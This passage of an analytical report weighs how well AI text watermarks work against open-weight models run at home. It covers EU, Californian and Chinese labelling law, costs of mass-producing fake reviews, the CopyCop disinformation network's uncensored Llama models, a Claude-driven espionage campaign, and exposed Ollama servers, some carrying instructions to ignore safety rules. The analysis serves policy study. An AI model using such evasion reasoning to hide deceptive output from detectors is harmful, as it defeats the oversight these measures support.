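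A manufacturer whose engineers generate repair instructions for their own machines could qualify for the exception, but a retailer whose marketing staff generate product descriptions for its website could not. A software company might not need the exception, because source code is outside the marking duty.

The main doubt is whether the words "under its own name or trademark" apply to an internal tool, which may have no name. The guidelines don't specify whether the firm's control over the tool is enough. Enforcement is also likely to be difficult, because an inspector who suspects a local model wrote an unmarked product description would need evidence from inside the firm.

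Because the firm is a deployer as well as a provider, it must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it, beyond spell-checking, and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Most product descriptions wouldn't need a visible label, but they would still need machine-readable marks.

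### A private person with a model at home

The Act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity from deployers' duties. The European Commission interprets this exemption broadly in paragraph 19, where its examples include a student who uses AI for homework and a person who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. A customer who generates an honest review of a coffee grinder at home and posts it would normally be exempt too.

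Paragraph 20 explains why the Commission can be generous to private users. Someone who makes a deepfake for a family Christmas card is excluded from the duty to label it, but the company that provided the AI system must still mark the image. When a person combines downloaded weights with separately downloaded software, however, there may be no provider to mark it.

Read literally, the Act might make a home user the provider. A system can be put into service for one's own use, and the exclusion in paragraph 19 doesn't cover providers' duties. But home users don't ordinarily put a system into service "under their own name or trademark", and requiring everyone who experiments with a model to offer a detector would be strange. A court would probably reject this reading, though the guidelines don't address it.

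The exclusion ends when the activity becomes professional, which includes regularly earning money from it. A person who writes paid reviews with a home model is therefore a deployer. But Article 50(4) requires deployers to label only deepfakes and text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest. An ordinary coffee-grinder review is neither, unless it raises something like a safety problem. EU consumer law separately prohibits traders from posting or commissioning fake reviews, whether a person or a model writes them.

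Shops and other websites don't become deployers by publishing what their users submit. The European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve existing marks, but Article 50 doesn't require them to look for or reject unmarked AI text.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024, as amended in 2025, has applied since 2 August 2026 to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. These providers must mark images, video and audio with hidden disclosures that identify the provider, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer a free detection tool. The Act does not require disclosures in text, so it would not affect the coffee-grinder review even if ChatGPT wrote it.

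California goes further than the EU in regulating open-weight image and audio models. From 1 January 2027, websites that let Californians download a generative system's source code or weights may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't place the required disclosures in its output. This rule treats weights as something that can be part of a regulated system, while the EU sharply separates models from systems. Article 50 puts no equivalent duty on sites that distribute models.

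Most models on a site like Hugging Face have far fewer than a million users, so their developers don't have to add disclosures themselves. The law doesn't plainly settle whether the site must still remove those models. The word "knowingly" also protects a site that doesn't know how a model behaves, and a model that produces marked pictures with one program may produce unmarked ones with another.

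California also requires a covered provider that licenses its system to make the licensee preserve the system's ability to add disclosures. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This works for a business customer with a contract, but a provider will rarely know what an anonymous person has done with a downloaded file.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, place duties on more parties. Services that generate content for the public must add hidden labels to file metadata and, in many cases, visible labels. App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling. Online platforms must look for hidden labels in files users upload. If a platform finds none but detects other signs of AI generation, it must tell the public that the content is suspected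 to be AI-generated.

Users who publish AI-generated content through an online platform must also declare it and use the platform's labelling function. This duty doesn't depend on where the model ran, so unlike the EU and California rules, it covers a person who generates text at home.

| Case | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab posts bare weights | No duty to mark, only encouragement | Possible duty for widely used image, video and audio models; hosting sites have a duty from 2027 | No clear duty unless the lab also offers a service |
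| Free desktop app with a model | Must mark | Must mark images, video and audio if it has over a million monthly users | App stores check labelling; the position of fully offline apps is less clear |
| Firm uses its own version internally | Must mark, unless the technical exception applies | No duty, because the system isn't public | Generally no duty while it offers no service to the public |
| Private person posts text from a home model | No duty to label | No duty | Must declare the text as AI-generated |

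China's rule requires home users to declare AI-generated text, but if they don't, a shop or platform still has to identify it. Plain text pasted into a review form has no metadata to inspect, so the platform must rely on the user's declaration or on traces in the writing.

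## Who would switch to a local model, and what would they give up?

Few rules require private individuals to label the output of models they run at home, so the amount of unmarked text depends largely on who wants to run one. A good gaming computer can now run models about as capable as the best hosted models were a year earlier. These models are good enough for fake reviews and most everyday questions, but they are a serious handicap for the hardest tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended network. People who mass-produce deceptive text therefore lose little by switching to a local model, but many abusers have stayed with hosted services, where companies can see what they are doing.

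### What fits on one graphics card

Memory is the main limit on a home machine. A graphics card (GPU) runs a model fastest when all the weights fit in the card's memory, with space left for the text being processed. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated what two of Nvidia's top gaming cards could hold. It assumed that users quantize the weights to 4 bits, which takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter, and that the model handles up to 8,000 tokens at a time. The newer card, the RTX 5090, then cost just under $2,500.

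| Memory, in gibibytes | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Total on the card | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| Space for 8,000 tokens of text | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Other overhead | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Left for the weights | 13.8 | 21.2 |
| Largest model that fits | about 27 billion parameters | about 40 billion |
| Largest model if the text runs to 20,000 tokens | about 11 billion | about 25 billion |

The last row applies the same formula to the long outputs of models that reason at length before they answer. This estimate is pessimistic, because some software can shrink the space the text needs. A short review leaves more room for the model. If the prompt and the review together take 500 tokens, even the older card can hold a model of nearly 40 billion parameters.

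Epoch AI then collected scores for the best open-weight models below these sizes. It drew one trend line through those scores and another through those of the best models of any kind, and measured how many months apart the lines were. The small models lagged by about 7 months on two tests of science and general knowledge, 6 months on a composite index that includes both tests, and 12 months on LM Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

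The LM Arena votes are probably the best guide to ordinary writing, since they record what people prefer to read. In August 2025, the best model that could run on a single gaming card scored 1,382 and GPT-5 scored 1,461. If one model leads another by *d* points, the predicted probability that people prefer its answer is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), which is 61 percent for a 79-point lead. People would therefore have preferred the local model's answer in about two comparisons out of five.

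Epoch AI doesn't appear to have repeated the one-card estimate, but data it published in May 2026 allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 35 billion parameters, few enough to run on an RTX 5090. It scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year earlier, scored 142.0. These scores suggest a lag of about 10 to 12 months, although the margin of error is wide and the Qwen score is for Alibaba's hosted version, not a quantized copy run at home.

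Some laptops can hold larger models than a gaming graphics card can, because their processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the score of the best model a MacBook Pro could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in the two years to May 2026. That is a large improvement, though it doesn't mean the best model became 4.7 times as capable.

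### Open models that need a server

The strongest open-weight models don't fit on any of these machines. Intelligibberish (2026), a site that ranks models for home users, lists Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 as suitable only for servers. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, and at 0.54 bytes per parameter, its weights alone would fill 17 RTX 5090 cards.

The much shorter lag that people often quote applies only to these large models. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than the best open model available. The test was generous, since an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of simulated reruns of the data. When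 Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

Open models may trail closed ones by even more than six months. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. It measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. DeepSeek R1, for example, matched several of OpenAI's o1-preview's scores 4.3 months later. Across 17 benchmarks, the recent gap was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. Part of that difference may be an artefact of the testing, since testers often reach open models through hosting companies that may run them slightly badly, and closed developers have had some access to the questions in a few of the "private" tests.

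| Comparison with the best closed models | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| One gaming card, four measures | August 2025 | 6–12 months |
| One gaming card, rough update | February 2026 | 10–12 months |
| Any open model, Epoch Capabilities Index | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Any open model, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Any open model, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
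| Any open model, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Any open model, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For home users, the lag is several months longer than all the figures for models of any size. A company or government agency can buy or rent a server and run the largest open models without anyone else controlling the decoder, so it faces only the shorter lag.

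### How many everyday questions a small model can answer

A lag in months doesn't show how often a user would notice the difference. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tested more than 20 models on over a million queries and found that small local models could handle 88.7 percent of single-turn chat and reasoning queries. The rate varied by subject, and it covers only single exchanges. An agent that had to complete 50 steps in a row, with a 98 percent chance of success at each, would finish the job only 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

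*As We May Search* (2026) ran a much smaller test on an ordinary M1 laptop. It gave four small local models and OpenAI's hosted gpt-4o-mini the same 300 search questions, along with passages that might contain the answers. On the 147 questions that had a known short answer, the best local model included the right answer nearly as often as gpt-4o-mini (within 4 percentage points). This shows that an old laptop can do a common job about as well as a service that many people were satisfied with. It doesn't show that a laptop can match the best hosted models of 2026, because gpt-4o-mini was a cheap model from 2024.

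Writing a plausible 150-word review is easier than answering most of these queries. It requires no long chain of reasoning, and few readers will check the details.

### What a day of posts costs

Suppose someone wants a home computer to write 150-word posts, at about 200 tokens each, around the clock. On an RTX 4090, Qwen 3.6 27B generates about 38 tokens per second, according to the hardware guide SpecPicks, and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B generates 100 to 120, according to Intelligibberish. The larger model is faster because it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Neither site is authoritative, but Classmethod (2026) measured a similar 108 tokens per second for the faster model on a different desktop machine.

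The table assumes that the computer draws 500 watts, electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a $3,000 machine lasts three years.

| | Qwen 3.6 27B | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, tokens per second | 38 | 100 |
| Posts per day | about 16,400 | about 43,200 |
| Electricity per day | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Electricity per 1,000 posts | 15 cents | 6 cents |
| The same with the cost of the machine | 31 cents | 12 cents |

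If the slower model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each post, its output would fall considerably, to about 1,500 posts a day, and electricity would cost $1.60 per thousand posts.

Hosted models can be cheaper still. In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, Sagrista Selles gives the price of DeepSeek V4 Flash as 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens, and suspects that it is heavily subsidised. At that price, a thousand posts, each with a 200-token prompt, would cost about 8 cents. Either way, using a suitable computer one already owns saves almost nothing, and buying one just for this would lose money.

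A real campaign would also need very little computing. A Russian network known as CopyCop at one stage published over 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. If each article had 600 words, the slower model could write a month's output in under five days on one card. Getting websites, accounts and an audience is harder than producing the text.

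### Reasons that have nothing to do with watermarks

Many people run local models for reasons unrelated to marking. *As We May Search* mentions privacy and offline use. A reader who commented on *How far behind are open models?* has access to Claude Opus 4.6 but sometimes programs with a local Qwen model because the weaker model needs closer supervision, which helps the reader keep understanding the code. Sagrista Selles, a hobbyist, found models that ran on home hardware too weak for productive work until the Qwen 3.6 models came out in 2026.

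Software may also make the choice for people. *Intelligence per Watt* proposes that applications send easy queries to a local model and hard ones to the cloud. In its tests, this cut energy, computing and cost by 60 to 80 percent. A router that chose correctly 80 percent of the time still achieved about 80 percent of the possible savings. Such an application would probably write a short product review on the user's own machine, and the user might not know it. In the EU, the company behind the application would have to mark the text, but a hobbyist offering a free version might not have to.

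These users aren't trying to hide anything, and many would presumably leave watermarking on if their software included it. But because their text is unmarked, a missing watermark is weaker evidence of deception.

### Campaigns that ran their own models

CopyCop is the best-documented case of a deceptive campaign running its own models. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, counts more than 300 websites the network set up in 2025, most posing as local news outlets or political groups. The company thinks it very likely that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, operates them with support from Russian military intelligence, the GRU. According to the Washington Post and the US Treasury, the GRU also paid for the servers that run the models.

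Recorded Future concludes that the network probably uses one of two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which other people had altered to remove its refusals. The evidence is indirect but comes from several directions:

- A web address linked to Dougan had a login page for software that people use to chat with models on their own servers.
- Dougan showed French television a script that called a program for running local models, and claimed in the interview not to rely on commercial services.
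- At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan described retraining an uncensored Llama model on articles from Russian state media.

Dougan complained that Western models were biased against Russian views, and the network adopted its own models before the large companies began marking text widely, so watermarks had nothing to do with this choice. Restrictions on what hosted models will write can therefore lead people to produce unmarked text even if they have never heard of a watermark.

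Using a local model lowered the quality of the network's articles. A February 2025 article on one of its fake American news sites included leftover model output offering to rewrite the text and giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023. Other articles contained requests for clearer instructions. Recorded Future attributes such mistakes partly to the removal of refusals, which can make a model worse at following instructions.

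But the operators could have used a much better model. Llama 3 8B scores 9 on the Artificial Analysis index in Epoch AI's data, while a DeepSeek model from January 2025 that fits on one high-end gaming card scores 41. They may not have needed a better model. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own stories or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news. Much of the AI text seems meant to make the sites look like real newspapers, which it can do even if hardly anyone reads it closely.

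Evidence about fraud and hacking is less specific. WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals in 2023, ran on GPT-J, an early open-weight model, and a successor appeared in 2025. Most WormGPT customers used it as a hosted service. The host had no interest in refusing requests or marking the output, so customers could avoid marking without running a model themselves.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. It explained that attackers were combining freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency didn't specify how many attackers used open models, or whether they ran them on their own machines. It found that the agents were noisy and easy to detect, and that the attacks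 exploited only familiar weaknesses. Attackers who exploit only familiar weaknesses can manage with a model that is some months behind the best ones.

Resellers sell access to hosted models through accounts that the buyer doesn't own. The company hosting the model still runs the decoder, so any watermark remains in the text, but the account records lead to the reseller rather than the attacker.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that governments could no longer keep strong hacking ability out of the wrong hands, because open-weight models had caught up with closed ones. Epoch AI's later figure of 6 to 7 months suggests that open-weight models still lag, but by so little that restricting a closed model would delay the spread of its abilities only for a limited time.

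### Abusers who stayed with hosted models

AI companies' threat reports describe many cases of abuse on hosted services. One was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 and gave the maximum risk score of 100. A state-backed group had built software around Claude that let the model carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. The group used Claude even though it must have known that Anthropic could see its requests and close its accounts.

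These reports can't show what proportion of abusers use hosted models. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed Anthropic's data, points out that a company sees only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid being monitored. Nobody has a comparable view of how local models are misused. Investigators learned about CopyCop's models because the operators left traces in articles and Dougan talked about them in public. A group that proofread more carefully and said less in public might never appear in a report.

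The same blind spot makes trends hard to interpret. Anthropic's data showed an 8.6 percent fall in the use of Claude to improve phishing messages. Mishcon de Reya takes this as a sign that criminals have moved on to more valuable uses of AI. But phishing messages are short and simple enough for a small local model to write, so some phishers may have moved to models that Anthropic can't see.

### Do watermarks catch only the honest?

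Critics of watermarking often argue that it identifies only people who have no reason to hide. The argument depends on three claims:

- People who want to deceive know that hosted services mark their output.
- They can switch to an unmarked model cheaply.
- Their text is hardly any worse afterwards.

If all three claims are true, deceivers will leave and only people who don't mind being identified will remain. But the claims are true of only some deceivers.

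Anyone can find out about the watermarks, since the companies announce them and EU law requires them. But many people who write the occasional fake review have probably never looked into it. Carelessness isn't confined to amateurs either, since even a state-funded network published articles with the model's own remarks still in them.

Knowing about a watermark also matters only if someone checks for it. Most shops can't run Anthropic's text detector, so a person who posts fake reviews written by Claude has little to fear from the watermark. If shops could test every review and delete the marked ones, the writers would soon notice and look for an alternative. The critics' argument therefore becomes stronger as detectors become more widely used. A regulator who checked a sample of text months later, without announcing which texts were marked, would give deceivers much less reason to change.

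**The cost of switching.** Electricity and computing cost next to nothing, as the worked example shows. The larger expense is the user's time, which is spread over however many reviews they want. If finding, installing and adjusting a local model takes four hours, and the user values an hour at $20, that adds $8 to the cost of each review for someone who wants ten, but less than a cent for someone who wants 10,000. A restaurant owner who wants a few flattering reviews may therefore not bother, while a professional will hardly notice the cost.

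People can also switch to a hosted service that doesn't mark text, which takes less effort than installing software to run a model at home. This makes the critics' claim about cost more plausible, though it also means that local models are not the only reason for it.

Switching to a local model sacrifices little quality for reviews, comments and filler articles. In 2025, people would have preferred GPT-5's answers to those of a model that runs on one graphics card only about 61 percent of the time, and a fake review only has to be believable. CopyCop managed with much lower quality. Once a local model writes well enough for a task, improvements in hosted models give a deceiver no reason to switch back.

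A lag of a few months can decide whether a difficult intrusion succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute has built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer might not get the same help. Still, an attacker with a target like this has a strong reason to seek access to the newest hosted model, even if it marks its output.

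Defenders of watermarking reply that convenience keeps many abusers on services that watermark their output. The threat reports support this up to a point, since people who accept the risk that a company will read their prompts and close their accounts are unlikely to leave over a watermark. But the best evidence comes from hacking, where text watermarks are of little use because attacks consist mostly of code and commands, which carry less of a watermark than prose. Watermarks would be most useful against fake reviews, propaganda and phishing, but local models are good enough for those tasks.

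The reply still holds for careless, small-scale deception, which may account for most of the deceivers but little of the deceptive text. Suppose 80 people each post ten fake reviews through a marked service, while 20 professionals each post 1,000 with local models. A perfect watermark detector would catch 80 percent of the people but fewer than 4 percent of the reviews (800 out of 20,800). That would help a shop that wanted to warn or ban dishonest sellers, but it would hardly change the shop's product ratings.

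## What fraction of AI traffic would escape?

The share of AI traffic that escapes detection depends on whether one counts people or texts. A detector can catch most dishonest reviewers at least once and still miss nearly all of their reviews. Nobody appears to have measured the share directly for any large population. Measuring it would require knowing which unmarked texts came from AI, which is the problem marks are meant to solve.

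The evidence allows rough estimates. More than half of the world's AI-generated text probably escapes today, mostly because hosted services that could mark their output don't. Local models probably produce a small share of the text that escapes, but that share would grow if more hosts marked their output.

### What to count

"AI traffic" could mean every token models generate, the AI text that strangers read, the web requests that agents make, or abusive messages. Suppose an agent opens 40 pages about coffee grinders, writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and posts a 400-token review. It has generated 2,400 tokens, of which strangers read only 400, and made 41 web requests. If the review is fake, it has also sent one abusive message.

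The same job can escape in one count but not in another. If the agent uses Claude but doesn't sign its requests, the review carries a watermark while all 41 requests go out unsigned. The counts also weight people differently. A programmer whose coding agent produces millions of tokens a day has a large effect on the first count but may not appear in the second.

### A formula for the escape share

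Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of AI text that come from closed hosted models, hosted open-weight models and locally run models, so that *a* + *b* + *c* = 1. A rented cloud machine belongs in *c* if the customer chooses the software. Let *m_a* and *m_b* be the fractions of the two hosted kinds that carry a mark, and let *d* be the chance that a detector finds a mark that is there. Detectors then catch *d*(*a*·*m_a* + *b*·*m_b*) of all AI text, and the rest escapes:

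*E* = 1 − *d*(*a*·*m_a* + *b*·*m_b*)

The formula treats all local output as unmarked, which is slightly too pessimistic if some developers embed watermarks in their weights. It also assumes that whoever checks the text has the right detectors. For anyone without access to a text detector, *d* is 0 and the escape share is 1, however much text the hosts mark.

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. Closed hosted models produce 65 percent of AI text, hosted open-weight models 30 percent and local models 5 percent. Hosts mark 80 percent of the closed models' text and 10 percent of the open-weight models' text, and detectors find nine marks in ten. Then:

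*E* = 1 − 0.9 × (0.65 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.1) = 0.505, or about 0.51

If every host marked everything, *E* would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145, or about 0.15.

| Why the text escapes (invented figures) | Partial marking | Full marking by hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Closed hosted model, no mark | 0.130 | 0 |
| Hosted open-weight model, no mark | 0.270 | 0 |
| Marked, but the detector misses it | 0.055 | 0.095 |
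| Local model | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Total | 0.505 | 0.145 |

Unmarked hosted text makes up nearly four-fifths of the first total. The amount of local text is the same in both totals, but it makes up a tenth of the first and about a third of the second. An error in *c* therefore matters little now but would matter more later. If local models produced 10 percent of AI text instead of 5, and the hosted shares shrank in proportion, *E* would rise from 0.51 to 0.53 under partial marking and from 0.15 to 0.19 under full marking.

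Marking could also change the shares. Almost 30 percent of ChatGPT users surveyed by OpenAI said they would use the service less if it added watermarks, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). Survey answers don't always predict behavior, and with full marking these users would have no unmarked host to move to. But if a tenth of hosted text moved to local models, *E* under full marking would rise from 0.15 to 0.23.

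### Open-weight models on two gateways

The best public evidence on *b* comes from gateways, services that pass developers' requests to many companies' models and count the tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens from one gateway, OpenRouter. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens had risen to about a third by late 2025.

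Open-weight models' share then grew quickly. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that Chinese open models alone had passed 50 percent of OpenRouter's usage by that summer. Tunguz, an investor, puts all open-weight models at 69.1 percent of the tokens in a mid-2026 snapshot, excluding models not named in the data.

The web-hosting company Vercel runs another gateway, mainly for finished applications. In June 2026, open-weight models handled 29 percent of its tokens, up from 11 percent in April, and accounted for just under 4 percent of spending, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that their share rose to 36 percent of tokens and 8.6 percent of spending in July.

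The last column below shows the formula's result with each share as *b*. The calculation keeps the invented values for marking and detection and leaves out local models, whose use the gateways can't record.

| Measure | Open-weight share | Escape share |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel, spending, June 2026 | 4% | 0.31 |
| Vercel, tokens, June 2026 | 29% | 0.46 |
| OpenRouter, tokens, late 2025 | about 33% | 0.49 |
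| Vercel, tokens, July 2026 | 36% | 0.51 |
| OpenRouter, tokens, mid-2026 | 69% | 0.72 |

Spending is a poor guide because open-weight tokens are cheap, and cheap text can deceive people as well as expensive text can. The 4 percent spending figure makes hosted open-weight models seem unimportant, but they handled more than a quarter of the gateway's tokens.

The gateways' token figures probably overstate the open-weight share of all hosted text. Most people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini do so through the companies' own apps or contracts, and that use doesn't appear in a gateway's records. Developers who want to compare or mix models have the most reason to use a gateway. Vercel's count, however, misses some open-weight use because it includes only four developers that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai). It omits, for example, a Qwen model that another company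 hosts.

Gateways also miss local use entirely. *State of AI* found that small models were losing share on OpenRouter, but *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, objects that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters are the ones people run on their laptops and graphics cards. Mozilla.ai has an interest in making this point, since it offers a tool for tracking such use, but the objection is right because small models' share of a hosted service can fall while their use at home rises.

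Finally, many of the tokens that pass through a gateway are never read. Aubakirova and colleagues count both the user's prompt and the model's answer, including its hidden reasoning. They also found that roleplay was unusually popular, and people rarely share these stories with strangers.

### Which hosted text carries a watermark

The companies' own announcements give some idea of *m_a*. The table shows text watermarks only.

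| Product | Where its text is watermarked | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in Anthropic's apps and API and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | Worldwide | Six older models, if the user changes the randomness settings |
| ChatGPT and Codex | EU only | Everywhere else |
| OpenAI's API | Worldwide, if the customer opts in | Off by default, and available only for some models |
| OpenAI's models on other companies' clouds | Planned in October 2026 | Depends on the cloud partners |
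| Google's models | Most generated text | No breakdown by product |
| Meta's and Microsoft's assistants | Both companies have signed the EU code | Coverage outside the EU is unclear |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba | Not on the EU code's November list of signatories | Coverage is unclear |
| Locally run models | Nowhere by default | A user can add a watermark, and a developer can embed one in the weights |

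Anthropic lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several that it released before the EU rules applied. The OpenAI rows come from Search Engine Journal, which notes that OpenAI hadn't said whether EU users could turn off the watermark. The Google row is based on a brief remark in Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. The EU's grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, so watermark coverage there may now be wider than these announcements suggest.

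Images and audio would need a separate table. OpenAI watermarks images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and has watermarked supported audio since July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It also lets anyone check a file for a watermark. A shop can therefore test a ChatGPT picture of a coffee grinder, but not a ChatGPT review of it, because the text has no watermark.

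Combining the text policies with Vercel's July shares gives an estimate for one real population. Anthropic handled 29.8 percent of the tokens, OpenAI 12.8 percent, Google 10.7 percent and DeepSeek about a quarter. The table again uses a 90 percent detection rate for marks.

| Companies that mark all their text | Share of Vercel's tokens | Escape share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30% | 0.73 |
| Anthropic and Google | 41% | 0.64 |
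| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 53% | 0.52 |
| The same three and DeepSeek | 78% | 0.30 |
| Every company on the gateway | 100% | 0.10 |

The first two rows are closest to the present, because customers reach OpenAI through its API, where the watermark is off unless they ask for it. Even 0.73 may be too low, because a 90 percent detection rate is generous when coding is the largest use of Vercel's gateway and code generally carries a weaker watermark than prose.

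The table also shows that the escape share depends heavily on a few companies. If OpenAI switched its watermark on by default and DeepSeek adopted one, the share on this gateway would fall from 0.64 to 0.30. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so customers who disliked the watermark could buy the same model from a host that doesn't add one. OpenRouter alone had more than 70 providers in 2025. A watermark on OpenAI's closed models would be harder to avoid this way, because only OpenAI and its partners offer them.

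### Counting local models

Evidence on *c* is much weaker. No published survey seems to have asked people what share of their AI text comes from models on their own machines. Download counts don't help much, because one download can serve a whole office, and an automated test may download the same file every night.

Several groups have instead scanned the internet for Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models. An Ollama server that is reachable from the internet will list its models on request, so researchers can count these machines without breaking into them. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) probed every address in the internet's older IPv4 system daily for a year. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a joint project with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices. For *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the blogger insecurestack searched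 Shodan, an index of such devices. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a scan by the security company Rapid7.

| Scan | Period | Exposed Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, one day | 13 February 2026 | 16,059 |
| Xu and colleagues, whole year | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 addresses |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | 175,108, of which about 23,000 persistent |
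| insecurestack, using Shodan | April 2026 | over 25,000 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

The two totals over 150,000 count every address that ever answered. More than a quarter of the addresses in the year-long study appeared on only one day, and the median address lasted five days. Many internet providers change home customers' addresses from time to time, so these totals may count one machine more than once. The number of servers exposed at any one time was probably in the low tens of thousands.

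Much of the remaining variation comes from differences in search method. In September 2025, a Shodan search by Cisco Talos found only 1,139 servers, while Xu and colleagues were finding at least nine times as many on an ordinary day. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys found 63 percent growth in exposed AI infrastructure of all kinds over nine months, so the low Rapid7 figure probably doesn't mean that people have stopped running exposed servers.

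None of these scans can count ordinary home users. After a normal installation, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so it is invisible from outside. It becomes visible when someone changes a setting or installs it in a way that opens it to the network. The official version for Docker, a system developers use to package software, does this by default unless a firewall blocks it. The scans therefore over-represent servers that developers set up, often on rented machines. Their results also differ on how many servers are in homes. Xu and colleagues found that the five networks with the most exposed servers all belonged to cloud or hosting companies, whereas SentinelLABS placed 56 percent of its hosts on telephone and broadband networks under one classification and 32 percent under another.

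The exposed servers probably produce only a small part of the world's AI text. If all 16,059 ran nonstop at 38 tokens per second, the speed of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on a good gaming graphics card, they would generate about 1.6 trillion tokens a month. Most must be idle much of the time. Vercel's gateway alone handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, though that total probably includes prompts.

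The remaining machines are ones nobody can observe. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, puts the number of people who regularly use generative AI at 2.5 billion. Because output is very uneven, a small number of machines could account for a local share of 5 percent. If everyone produced the same amount of text, that share would mean that 125 million people used only local models, which seems high. But if the average user has AI write ten short posts a day, fewer than 30,000 home machines could match those 125 million people by writing 43,200 posts a day each, which a gaming card can do with a fast model.

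Counting users therefore can't determine *c*. A range of 1 to 10 percent of all generated tokens seems reasonable, but it is a guess. The exact value hardly affects today's escape share, for the reason given above.

### Abusive messages and borrowed servers

For abusive messages, *c* could be far higher, because much of the evidence about who runs local models for deception comes from operators careless enough to reveal it. A spammer without a graphics card could also use an exposed server like those found in the scans. Someone who left a server open by accident is unlikely to have added a watermark.

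Rapid7 saw signs that strangers had accessed 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it scanned, or 55 percent. The signs included oddly named models that visitors had created and, on 1,817 servers, models loaded from bare numerical addresses. This shows that visitors could use the servers, but not that they wrote spam with them. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 hosts, about one in 870, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules. Its method could detect only instructions that a server displayed publicly.

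We can learn almost nothing from figures for malicious bots about how many fake reviews or phishing messages come from AI, let alone from a local model. Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026) reports that DataDome, which sells bot protection, recorded a 124 percent rise in malicious bot activity in the year to June 2026. But 71 percent of the malicious traffic was scraping, which means copying a site's content automatically. Scrapers don't write text, and many use no language model.

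### Ranges for text

The next table applies the formula to three populations, with a favourable and an unfavourable set of inputs for each. The inputs are judgements based on the evidence above.

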